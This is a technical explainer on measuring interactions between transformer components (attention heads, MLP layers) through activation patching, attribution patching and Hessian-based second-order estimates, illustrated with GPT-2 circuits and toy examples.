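# Second-order gradient approximations of interactions between model components

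## What is an interaction between two components of a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal computations. Much of this work is localisation, which means finding the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. The standard test is to change the output of one part, run the rest of the network, and measure how much this affects the final answer.

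Changing two components of a model together can change its output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. This difference is their interaction. Measuring it exactly takes an extra run of the model for every pair of components, so researchers also estimate interactions from second derivatives, which describe how the effect of a small change to one component depends on a small change to the other.

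### Transformers and their components

The networks in this report are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token's position, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many interpretability papers use as their test case, this vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the final stream is the sum of the token's starting embedding and everything the layers added.

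An *attention head* moves information between positions. At each position, it multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. The head scores each position up to and including the receiving one by taking the dot product of its key with the receiving position's query. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum, giving positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the receiving position.

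An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It maps the stream to a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function called GeLU to each one, and maps the result back to the stream. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

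A *component* is any part of the network whose output a researcher can overwrite on its own, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. The outputs of heads and MLP layers add up in one stream, but their effects on the answer need not add up, because early components supply part of the input to later ones, and because softmax, GeLU and the layer normalisation that rescales the stream ahead of each head and MLP layer are nonlinear.

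### Paired prompts and activation patching

A test of a component needs a behaviour and a way to score it. The most common benchmark, indirect object identification (IOI), comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model receives a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The paper's main metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

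The test also needs a contrasting prompt that differs from the original in one chosen respect. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" reverses the right answer and leaves the grammar unchanged. Wang and colleagues instead used prompts with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats and the task has no single answer. The choice matters because patching detects only components that respond differently to the two prompts. Components that register that the text is English, or that a name should come next, behave the same on both, so patching doesn't detect them.

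*Activation patching* then takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save the activation (the output) of each component of interest.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the original prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, let all later layers recompute, and record the metric.

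The effect of the patch is the metric in step 3 minus the metric in step 2. Researchers run the procedure in both directions. In "noising", the original is the clean prompt, on which the model behaves correctly, and the patch tends to break that behaviour. In "denoising", the original is the corrupted prompt, and the patch may restore the behaviour. Ablation, the removal of a component, fits the same scheme. In mean ablation, for example, the contrasting activation is the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts.

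Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can miss components that push against that answer. The logit difference is also better for measuring interactions because it is close to a linear function of the final residual stream. A probability passes through one more softmax, which would create an interaction between two components that merely add to the same logit.

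### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) per component per prompt. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* replaces the patched run with a faster linear approximation.

The *patch direction* of component $i$, written $\delta_i$, is its activation on the contrasting prompt minus its activation on the original prompt. The gradient of the metric is a list of slopes, one for each number in the activation, and each slope gives the rate at which the metric changes as that number moves and all the other patchable values in the list stay put. A backward pass, the same procedure that training uses, computes these slopes for every activation in the network at once. *Attribution patching* multiplies each entry of the patch direction by its slope and adds up the products:

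$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \nabla_{a_i} M \cdot \delta_i$$

$M$ is the metric and $a_i$ is the activation of component $i$. If the slope of $M$ with respect to one entry of $a_i$ is 2 and the patch would move that entry by 0.3, the entry contributes 0.6.

Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every component. Nanda estimated that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. He conceded that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a careful researcher would not patch everything blindly.

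A linear approximation works best for small changes in activations. On the IOI task, Nanda found that it agreed well with exact patching for head outputs and most layer outputs, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. He also judged it badly suited to patching several components together. It scores each component as if the rest of the network kept its original state, so it leaves out interactions, in which changing one component alters the effect of changing another.

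### The definition

To state the departure exactly, let $t$ be a list of fractions, one for each component, and let $F(t)$ be the metric when each component $i$ moves a fraction $t_i$ of the way along its patch direction. $F(0)$ is the metric on the unpatched run. When an earlier component feeds a later one, patching the earlier one changes what the later one computes. The later component's move therefore starts from the value it computes with the earlier one patched, and ends at its contrasting activation. This way, $t_i = 0$ always leaves component $i$ alone and $t_i = 1$ always patches it fully.

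For two components, write $F(t_i, t_j)$ with every other fraction at zero. The single effect of $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = F(1,0) - F(0,0)$$

and the interaction is

$$I_{ij} = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0).$$

A regrouping of the terms makes the meaning plainer:

$$I_{ij} = [F(1,1) - F(0,1)] - [F(1,0) - F(0,0)]$$

The first bracket is the effect of patching $i$ when $j$ is already patched, and the second is the effect when $j$ is untouched. The interaction is how much patching one component changes the effect of patching the other, and it is the same whichever component is patched first. The effect of patching both is exactly $\Delta_i + \Delta_j + I_{ij}$. For more than two components, the sum includes an interaction for every pair and terms for triples and larger groups.

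*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two toy circuits that show how an interaction can be positive or negative. Let the metric be 1 when the circuit works and 0 when it fails, and let each patch knock out one input.

- In an OR circuit either input is enough. Each single patch leaves the metric at 1, and the joint patch takes it to 0, so $I_{ij} = 0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$.
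- In an AND circuit both inputs are necessary. Each single patch already takes the metric to 0, and the joint patch can do no further harm, so $I_{ij} = 0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = +1$.

Noising one input at a time finds both inputs of the AND circuit and neither input of the OR circuit, and denoising does the reverse. But the interaction in these toy circuits has the same value whether we noise or denoise, because the formula uses the same four runs. In a real model the two values can differ, because the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt when we noise and on the corrupted prompt when we denoise.

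Derivatives are the small-step version of the same quantities. The slope of $F$ with respect to $t_i$ at the unpatched run is the attribution-patching estimate of component $i$'s single effect. The second derivative with respect to $t_i$ is the *diagonal term*. It measures how the curve bends as $i$ moves along its own patch direction, and adding half of it corrects the estimate of the single effect. The second derivative with respect to $t_i$ and $t_j$ is the *cross term*. It measures how fast the slope for $i$ changes as $j$ moves. The cross term is the small-step version of the bracketed difference above, and it estimates $I_{ij}$. The *Hessian* is the square table of all second derivatives of the metric. With respect to $t$, it has one row and one column per component, with the diagonal terms on its diagonal and the cross terms everywhere else.

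### Two MLP layers that overlap

GPT-2 small's Greater-Than circuit is a measured example. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and examined the two digits it predicted next. Across 10,000 prompts, the model assigned years after the starting year an average of 81.7 percentage points more total probability than the remaining years. Their contrasting prompts replace the last two digits of the starting year with "01", which removes the information about which endings are too early.

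In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 such prompt pairs and ablated the early MLP layers one at a time and in pairs, replacing each ablated layer's output with its mean over the "01" prompts. Their metric is the mean logit of the year endings above the starting year minus the mean logit of the rest. Layer numbers start at 0, so MLP1 and MLP2 are in the second and third layers.

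| MLP1 | MLP2 | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 0 |
| ablated | intact | −0.374 |
| intact | ablated | −0.517 |
| ablated | ablated | −1.107 |

The two single drops add up to 0.891, but the joint drop is 1.107. The remaining 0.216, about a fifth of the joint drop, is not explained by either ablation alone. In the regrouped formula, ablating MLP1 causes a drop of 0.374 when MLP2 is intact and 0.590 when MLP2 is already ablated.

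With the definition above,

$$I_{12} = -1.107 + 0.374 + 0.517 + 0 = -0.216.$$

Vaidvanathan and colleagues report the same quantity as +0.216 (95% confidence interval ±0.013) because their "cross-interaction" counts drops in the metric as positive. In this report, $I_{ij}$ is negative when the joint patch leaves the metric lower than expected from the two single effects. When both patches do damage, as in this example, a negative interaction means extra damage and a positive one means that the damage overlaps.

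The sign of the interaction gives evidence about the mechanism. If MLP2 only passed along what it received from MLP1, ablating MLP1 would destroy part of MLP2's contribution, so ablating both would cause a smaller drop than the sum of the two individual drops. Vaidvanathan and colleagues observed this pattern between MLP0 and MLP1. For MLP1 and MLP2, they conclude that the layers' functions overlap, so each matters more when the other is ablated. The pair therefore leans toward the toy OR circuit, though it is far from a pure OR.

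The value also depends on how one removes a layer. When they patched in the activation from each prompt's own "01" partner instead of the mean, $I_{12}$ was −0.194. An interaction between two components therefore depends on the metric and the choice of contrast, and any estimate has to be compared with exact patching that uses the same metric and contrast.

### Why estimate it

Researchers commonly rank components by their single effects and treat the top of the list as a circuit, the set of components responsible for the behaviour. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, note that cross terms don't change these rankings but do change the effect of patching the whole set. Shortlisting pairs by their single effects can also miss strong interactions, since in the OR circuit both single effects are zero and the interaction is as large as it can be.

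The 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small form 12,090 pairs, and each pair needs its own joint run on every prompt. The model's neurons form hundreds of millions of pairs. Attribution patching made it practical to scan every component individually and save exact runs for the promising ones. A way to estimate the cross terms with little compute would make the same approach practical for pairs.

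## How is an exact interaction related to second derivatives?

The exact interaction compares four runs at full patch size, while the cross term is a derivative at just one of them, the unpatched run. By Taylor's theorem, the exact interaction is the average of the mixed second derivative over all partial patches of the two components.

### The second-order expansion

Let $g_i$ be the slope of $F$ along $t_i$ at the unpatched run, and let $H_{ij}$ be the entries of the Hessian there. The second-order Taylor expansion is

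$$F(t) = F(0) + \sum_i g_i t_i + \tfrac12 \sum_i \sum_j H_{ij}\, t_i t_j + R(t),$$

where the remainder $R(t)$ holds everything of third order and above. The double sum visits each pair of components twice, once as $(i,j)$ and once as $(j,i)$. For a smooth function the order of differentiation makes no difference, so $H_{ij} = H_{ji}$ and the two visits add the same amount. They cancel the factor of one half for pairs, but not for the diagonal, which the sum visits once:

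$$F(t) = F(0) + \sum_i g_i t_i + \tfrac12 \sum_i H_{ii}\, t_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} H_{ij}\, t_i t_j + R(t).$$

Setting $t_i = 1$ and every other fraction to zero gives the single effect, $\Delta_i \approx g_i + \tfrac12 H_{ii}$. Attribution patching keeps only $g_i$. Setting both $t_i$ and $t_j$ to 1 gives the joint effect,

$$F(1,1) - F(0,0) \approx g_i + g_j + \tfrac12 H_{ii} + \tfrac12 H_{jj} + H_{ij}.$$

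Subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect leaves $I_{ij} \approx H_{ij}$. The diagonal terms drop out because they contribute the same amount to the joint effect as to the sum of the single effects. Better estimates of single effects therefore don't improve estimates of interactions.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses the same algebra for a different problem, the joint influence of a group of training examples on a model. Its quadratic term is the sum of a self-contribution from each example and twice the contribution of each pair. The pair terms make the group's influence non-additive.

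Patching all 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small together involves 12 diagonal terms and 66 cross terms, so many small interactions can add up to a large error in the predicted joint effect even when the predicted effect of each head alone is accurate.

The cross term is only the first term in the exact interaction. The interaction also includes all the products in the remainder $R$ that vanish in both single runs but appear in the joint run, such as $t_i^2 t_j$ and $t_i t_j^2$.

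### The interaction as an average over a square

An exact formula avoids the higher-order terms, which are awkward to list. $H_{ij}(s,t)$ denotes the mixed second derivative at the point where component $i$ has moved a fraction $s$ along its patch direction and component $j$ a fraction $t$. The formula follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus twice.

1. With $t_j$ held at some value $t$, the effect of patching $i$ is the integral of its slope: $F(1,t) - F(0,t) = \int_0^1 \partial_{t_i} F(s,t)\, ds$.
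2. The interaction is this effect at $t=1$ minus the same effect at $t=0$, so $I_{ij} = \int_0^1 \left[\partial_{t_i} F(s,1) - \partial_{t_i} F(s,0)\right] ds$.
3. The bracket is the change in the slope for $i$ as $j$ moves from unpatched to fully patched, which is the integral of $H_{ij}(s,t)$ over $t$.

Together these give

$$I_{ij} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 H_{ij}(s,t)\, dt\, ds.$$

The pairs $(s,t)$ fill a square whose corners are the four runs. The square has area one, so the integral is the average of the mixed derivative over it. A local estimate replaces this average with $H_{ij}(0,0)$, the mixed derivative at the unpatched corner. The estimate is exact when the mixed derivative is constant over the square, as it is for any quadratic $F$.

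Single effects obey a similar identity, and it shows where the factor of one half comes from:

$$\Delta_i = g_i + \int_0^1 (1-s)\, H_{ii}(s)\, ds.$$

Here $H_{ii}(s)$ is the second derivative after $i$ has moved a fraction $s$. The weight $1-s$ integrates to one half. Curvature near the start of the patch gets more weight because it affects the output over the rest of the path.

Both identities need $F$ to have continuous second derivatives. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that standard transformers meet this condition, because softmax, GeLU and layer normalisation are all smooth, as are the common replacements SiLU and RMSNorm. Networks built on ReLU, the function $\max(0,x)$, don't meet it. They are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the interactions come entirely from the kinks. For example, take $F(s,t) = \max(0, s+t-1)$. The joint run gives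 1 and the other three runs give 0, so the interaction is 1, but the mixed derivative is zero everywhere off the line $s+t=1$. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, before differentiating, which requires no retraining.

### A cubic example

The identity is easiest to check on a function simple enough to do by hand. Let the metric be $(u+v)^3$, where $u$ and $v$ are two one-number components that both equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting prompt. Each patch direction is $-1$, so

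$$F(s,t) = (2-s-t)^3.$$

The unpatched run gives 8, either single patch gives 1, and the joint patch gives 0. The single effects are $-7$ each, the joint effect is $-8$, and the interaction is $0 - 1 - 1 + 8 = 6$. The interaction is positive because either patch alone already removes most of the output, leaving little for the other to remove.

At the unpatched corner each slope is $-12$, and the diagonal terms and the cross term all equal 12. The expansion then gives these predictions:

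| Patch | First order | Second order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ only | −12 | −6 | −7 |
| $v$ only | −12 | −6 | −7 |
| both | −24 | 0 | −8 |
| interaction | 0 | 12 | 6 |

Adding half the diagonal term changes the estimated effect of each single patch from $-12$ to $-6$, close to the true $-7$. The interaction estimate is much less accurate, because the cross term has the right sign but is twice the right size. Its error is 6, the same as if we assumed no interaction. Added up, the second-order estimates give no change in the output when both components are patched, but the output actually falls from 8 to 0.

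The averaging identity explains why the local estimate is twice the exact interaction. The mixed derivative, $H_{uv}(s,t) = 6(2-s-t)$, is 12 at the unpatched corner, 6 at each single-patch corner and 0 at the joint corner. It is linear in $s$ and $t$, so its average over the square is its value at the centre, 6. A local estimate at the joint corner, which treats the contrasting prompt as the original, would be 0. That is too low by 6, the same amount by which the estimate at the unpatched corner is too high.

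### What controls the error

The error of a local estimate is the average difference between the mixed derivative across the square and its value at the corner:

$$I_{ij} - H_{ij}(0,0) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \left[H_{ij}(s,t) - H_{ij}(0,0)\right] dt\, ds.$$

Suppose that $H_{ij}(s,t)$ changes at a rate of at most $A$ as $s$ moves and at most $B$ as $t$ moves. These rates are third derivatives of $F$. At the point $(s,t)$ the mixed derivative has then changed by at most $As + Bt$, and since $s$ and $t$ each average one half over the square,

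$$\left|I_{ij} - H_{ij}(0,0)\right| \le \frac{A+B}{2}.$$

In the cubic example, $A = B = 6$, so the bound is 6, which equals the error. The bound is tight here because the derivative changes at a constant rate and in one direction. In most functions, some of the changes cancel and the error is smaller than the bound.

The size of the patches is one of two things that determine $A$ and $B$. The cross term scales with the product of the two patch sizes, while $A$ contains the square of $i$'s patch size times $j$'s, and $B$ contains $i$'s patch size times the square of $j$'s. Halving both patches divides the cross term by four and the bound by eight. If $u$ and $v$ each move from 1 to 0.5 instead of to 0, the exact interaction is 2.25 and the cross term is 3, so the error drops from 6 to 0.75.

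The accuracy of a local estimate also depends on how fast the network's curvature changes along the way. The estimate is accurate if the curvature is constant, even if it is strong, but it can be far off if the curvature is weak at the corner and strong elsewhere. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network that represents XOR, whose output is high when exactly one of two binary inputs is on and low otherwise. If the high output is 1 and the low output is 0, the interaction between the inputs, starting from both off, is $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$. But the network is flat around all four input combinations and curves only between them, so the Hessian at any of the four gives an estimate of 0.

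The bound has a standard version for single components. If the Hessian of the metric changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance along the patch, the error left after adding half the diagonal term is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $\|\delta\|$ is the length of the patch direction. Zhang and Wang tested this bound on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for each of 20 prompts. To estimate $L_3$, they computed the product of the Hessian and the patch direction at the start, middle and end of the patch, and took the fastest change. The resulting bound was at least as large as the actual error in 82.4% of cases, and the median bound was 3.4 times the error. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, the bound held in 95.0% of cases, with a median factor of 7.6.

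The bound can fail because $L_3$ is estimated from three points on a line. These may miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest, so the estimate tends to be too low. The failures in GPT-2 were concentrated in the first layer, where the median estimate of $L_3$ was 0.065, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle layers and 0.0001 in the last. Zhang and Wang attribute this partly to the longer path from early layers to the output. Gemma-2-2B had no such trend. Both checks cover only the diagonal term, so they are indirect evidence about cross terms, whose error depends on how the Hessian changes as two components move.

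Adding higher-order terms does not reliably fix the estimate for a large patch. A softmax over two scores is a sigmoid function of the difference between them, and the Taylor series of the sigmoid around zero diverges once the size of that difference exceeds $\pi$. Beyond that point, adding more terms eventually makes the estimate worse. The averaging identity doesn't depend on the series converging, so methods that sample derivatives at several points along a patch can be accurate even when a longer expansion is not.

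### A component and everything that bypasses it

Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply the averaging argument to ordinary, one-at-a-time patching, where noising and denoising often assign different importance to the same component. The difference is an interaction between the component and its *bypass*, which is everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the component. For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream that enters the layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. For an MLP layer, it is the residual stream that the MLP reads.

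Both the component and its bypass take one of two values, clean or corrupted, which gives four runs. With the bypass in the first slot and the component in the second, the interaction is

$$\text{INT} = Y(\text{clean},\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corr},\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean},\text{corr}) + Y(\text{corr},\text{corr}).$$

$Y$ is the metric, and researchers already do all four runs: the clean run, the denoising run, the noising run and the corrupted run. INT equals the drop in the metric when noising removes the component's clean output, minus the rise when denoising restores it. The drop and the rise differ greatly for the name mover head L9H9 in GPT-2 small (head 9 of layer 9), which copies the right name to the output in the IOI task. Restoring its clean output on the corrupted prompt raised the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it from the clean prompt lowered the logit difference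 by only 0.294, so its INT is $-2.281$.

Proposition 3.2 of their paper expresses this quantity as curvature. Let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in the component's output and in its bypass between the two prompts, and let $\Psi$ be the metric as a function of the stream to which both contribute. The component and the bypass add up in that stream, so the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$, and

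$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

$\bar H$ is the Hessian of $\Psi$ averaged over the parallelogram. The maximum is also over the parallelogram, and $\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$ is the largest second derivative in absolute value along any unit direction. The proof is the two-step integration above. INT is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of changing the two add, as they do when everything downstream is linear.

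The same proof applies to two heads in the same layer, since both write to the same residual stream and neither reads the other's output. Their interaction is $\delta_i^\top \bar H \delta_j$, where $\bar H$ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram spanned by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$.

The first evidence that distance matters comes from Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who ranked GPT-2 small's heads by noising effect and by denoising effect and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.996 when the prompts in a pair differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the contrasting prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. This fits the proposition, since similar prompts give short $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ and so a small upper bound on INT. A distant pair of prompts may still produce a small interaction, because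 the proposition gives only an upper bound.

A more direct test gradually moves a head's patched activation from its clean value to its corrupted value and measures INT at each step. For six IOI heads with different roles, INT's average over prompts grew about linearly with distance, becoming more negative for L9H9 and more positive for L8H6, a head that suppresses attention to the repeated name. The formula gives linear growth when only $\delta_M$ changes length and $\bar H$ stays roughly constant. If the bypass had moved along with the head, the growth would have been roughly quadratic.

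Any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance, but the line stayed nearly straight up to the full patch. So for these heads, the curvature barely changes in the head's own direction, at least on average over prompts. However, a local estimate also assumes that the curvature stays constant as the bypass moves, and the test doesn't check this because it holds the bypass at its full length.

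The evidence for the zero conditions comes from Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know exactly what each network computes. Tracr stores each program variable in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. INT can therefore be nonzero only if an operation that uses the component's output also uses something else that the corruption changes, as when a program compares two counts. In 99 of 129 compiled programs from a standard benchmark, INT was below $10^{-5}$ in absolute value for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

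The Tracr result supports the separability condition but provides little evidence about the size of $\bar H$ in trained models. It also implies that these compiled programs are a poor test of interaction estimators, since a method that always returned zero would be right most of the time.

The formula is linear in the bypass change $\delta_B$, which is the sum of the changes from the token embedding and the earlier components, so INT is a sum of one contribution from each. These contributions can have opposite signs and cancel, so a head with an INT near zero may still interact strongly with particular components. Measuring those interactions requires pairwise patching or a pairwise estimate.

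### Overwriting and adding

When $i$ feeds a component $j$ in a later layer, there are two ways to apply the second patch, an ambiguity that does not arise in the parallelogram. *Overwriting*, the convention in the definition of $F$, sets $j$ to its activation on the contrasting prompt. *Adding* lets $j$ compute its value with $i$ patched, then adds the patch direction $\delta_j$ to it.

The smallest example is a linear model with output $y = u + w$, in which $w$ copies $u$. If $u$ is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, $w$ has the same two values, and both patch directions are $-1$.

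| Patch | Overwriting | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| neither | $1 + 1 = 2$ | $1 + 1 = 2$ |
| $u$ only | $0 + 0 = 0$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |
| $w$ only | $1 + 0 = 1$ | $1 + 0 = 1$ |
| both | $0 + 0 = 0$ | $0 - 1 = -1$ |
| interaction | 1 | 0 |

The two methods give different results only in the joint run. There, the patch to $u$ has already lowered $w$ to 0. Overwriting $w$ leaves it at 0, while adding the change lowers it to $-1$.

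Under adding, the interaction is zero for every linear network, so a nonzero interaction always indicates a nonlinearity. Under overwriting, an interaction can also arise because one component passes on what it got from the other. Here, patching $u$ already makes the change that patching $w$ would have made. A disadvantage of adding is that the joint run sets $w$ to $-1$, a value it takes on neither prompt. In a real network, such a run may push later layers into states that no prompt produces.

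The averaging identity holds for both versions, as long as the derivatives and the four runs use the same one. The two cross terms are different, however. Let $J\delta_i$ be the first-order change in $j$'s computed value when $i$ moves along its patch direction. Under overwriting, a patch to $j$ only has to cover the distance that remains, which is $\delta_j - J\delta_i$ to first order once $i$ has moved. Differentiating gives

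$$H_{ij}^{\text{overwrite}} = H_{ij}^{\text{add}} - \nabla_{a_j} M \cdot J\delta_i.$$

The last term is the first-order effect of $i$ that runs through $j$. In the linear model it equals $-1$, and subtracting it from the 0 obtained by adding gives the 1 obtained by overwriting.

In the Greater-Than circuit, the interaction between MLP0 and MLP1 is $+0.286$ in the sign convention of $I_{ij}$. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute it to MLP1's reliance on MLP0, but their patches overwrite, so the number combines that reliance with any curvature the two layers share. A fifth run that applies both patches, but adds MLP1's instead of overwriting, would separate the two.

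The methods for measuring or estimating interactions differ in which version they assume:

- Exact patching of several components overwrites. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a patch to a set of components as replacing all their values with those from the reference prompt, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues do the same.
- The second-order correction of Zhang and Wang patches one component at a time. The choice makes no difference there, because a single patch applied either way puts the component at the same value.
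- Estimates for pairs that multiply the Hessian of the metric by a patch direction assume adding. The backward passes differentiate the network as it normally runs, so a shift in $i$ flows through $j$ and a shift in $j$ comes on top. To estimate what exact patching measures, a researcher has to subtract the extra term or build the overwriting into the forward pass and differentiate through that.
- Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, and Expected Hessians, which average over many baselines, were designed for input features. No input feature computes its value from another, so overwriting and adding coincide. They come apart when a researcher applies the same formulas to components in different layers, and the result then depends on whether the later component recomputes, keeps its old value or takes an added shift.

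The choice also matters for methods that assume interactions are negligible. Kramár and colleagues test several ways of finding important components by patching many at once, which assume that the effect of a set is roughly the sum of its members' single effects. In the linear model, overwriting gives single effects of $-2$ and $-1$ but a joint effect of $-2$. The assumption fails even without nonlinearity because one component feeds the other.

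## How can all pairwise interactions be estimated without patching every pair?

The cross terms of $N$ components form an $N \times N$ table. Computing the table one entry at a time would take about as many calculations as patching every pair. A *Hessian-vector product* (HVP) multiplies the Hessian by a vector the researcher chooses, and one HVP fills a whole row.

### Computing the product

The Hessian is often too large to compute. At a single position, the outputs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads contain 110,592 numbers, so the matrix of second derivatives has about 12 billion entries. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, had the same problem with neural network weights. He noted that the Hessian is commonly used to multiply vectors, and derived a way to get the product without computing the matrix. The method works for any function that a backward pass can differentiate,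 including $F$.

It starts from the fact that the Hessian describes how the gradient changes. If $t$ moves a small distance $r$ along a vector $x$, the gradient changes by about $r$ times $Hx$:

$$Hx \approx \frac{\nabla F(t + r x) - \nabla F(t)}{r}.$$

This requires only one extra gradient, but $r$ is hard to choose. If $r$ is large, the result is a poor approximation of the derivative. If it is tiny, the formula subtracts two nearly equal vectors, and rounding errors dominate the difference. Pearlmutter avoided choosing $r$ by differentiating the gradient equations with respect to it. The result is exact and takes about as much computation as another gradient.

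Current software libraries do this differentiation automatically. Interpretability researchers usually run two backward passes, a form that Pearlmutter credits to Werbos (1988):

1. *Forward pass.* Run the original prompt with each component's output changed from $a_j$ to $a_j + t_j\delta_j$, and set every $t_j$ to zero. The zeros leave the output as it was, but the library can now differentiate with respect to $t$.
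2. *First backward pass.* Compute the gradient $g$ of the metric with respect to $t$. Its entries are the attribution-patching scores. Tell the library to record the operations of this pass as well, so that it can differentiate $g$ in turn.
3. *Multiplication.* Choose a vector $x$ with one number per component and compute the single number $g \cdot x = \sum_i g_i x_i$.
4. *Second backward pass.* Differentiate $g \cdot x$ with respect to $t$. Since $x$ is constant, the slope with respect to $t_j$ is $\sum_i H_{ij} x_i$, which is entry $j$ of $Hx$.

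In the cubic example, $F(s,t) = (2-s-t)^3$, both entries of the gradient are $-3(2-s-t)^2$. Choosing $x = (1,0)$ keeps only the entry for $u$. Its derivative with respect to either fraction is $6(2-s-t)$, which equals $12$ at the unpatched run, so the HVP is $(12, 12)$. These are the diagonal term of $u$ and its cross term with $v$.

Step 1 adds a fixed $\delta_j$, so the cross terms follow the adding convention. For overwriting, the forward pass should output $a_j + t_j(a'_j - a_j)$, where $a'_j$ is the activation on the contrasting prompt and $a_j$ is the activation computed in the current run. At $t_j = 1$ this gives $a'_j$ regardless of changes to earlier components. In the linear model $y = u + w$, where $w$ copies $u$, the output becomes $(1-s) + (1-t)(1-s)$. Its mixed derivative is 1, which equals the overwriting interaction.

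In theory, a gradient takes about as much compute as two forward passes, and an HVP about as much as four. A 2024 ICLR blog post benchmarked both on an Nvidia A100 GPU, using an image network, ResNet34, and two transformers, ViT and BERT. In JAX with compilation, an HVP took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers, possibly because the PyTorch interface was still new. An HVP also needed two to three times as much memory as a gradient, because the second backward pass differentiates the first, so the library has to store intermediate results from the first backward pass as well as activations from the forward pass.

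That benchmark differentiated with respect to weights. For activations, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching plus one HVP took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching alone. Adding the HVP raised the time per prompt from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds on GPT-2 small and from 3.1 to 8.9 seconds on the open model Pythia-2.8B.

### One product per component

Let $x$ have a 1 in position $i$ and zeros everywhere else. The HVP is then row $i$ of the Hessian, which contains the diagonal term of $i$ and its cross terms with every other component. $N$ HVPs, one per component, fill the table. Each cross term appears twice, as $H_{ij}$ and $H_{ji}$, and comparing the two is a check on the code.

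A researcher can also compute several rows at once by batching copies of the same prompt, each with its own $t$ and component. The copies don't affect one another, so one pair of backward passes returns one row per copy. Memory use grows with the number of copies.

Measuring the off-diagonal terms for $n$ components requires $n$ HVPs, not on the order of $n^2$ as Zhang and Wang state. The count would be $n^2$ if the researcher kept only one number from each HVP. That would take more compute than exact patching, which needs only one joint forward pass per pair, because an HVP takes more compute than a forward pass.

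Even $n$ HVPs are more than necessary if the aim is only to predict the joint effect of patching a whole circuit. Let $x$ have a 1 for every member of the circuit and a 0 for every other component. Then

$$x \cdot Hx = \sum_i H_{ii} + 2\sum_{i<j} H_{ij},$$

with both sums over the circuit. Half of this, added to the members' attribution scores, is the second-order estimate of the joint effect. In the cubic example $x = (1,1)$ gives $Hx = (24, 24)$, and half of $x \cdot Hx$ is 24. This cancels the first-order estimate of $-24$, which reproduces the second-order prediction of 0 for the joint patch. One HVP therefore gives the combined contribution of all the interactions in a circuit, and $n$ HVPs are necessary only to tell the pairs apart.

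The table compares the compute needed to cover all pairs of heads on one prompt. The exact count includes the unpatched run, one run per head and one run per pair.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 523,776 |
| Exact patching, in forward passes | 10,441 | 524,801 |
| HVPs | 144 | 1,024 |
| HVPs in forward passes, at 4 each | 576 | 4,096 |
| HVPs in forward passes, at 15 each | 2,160 | 15,360 |

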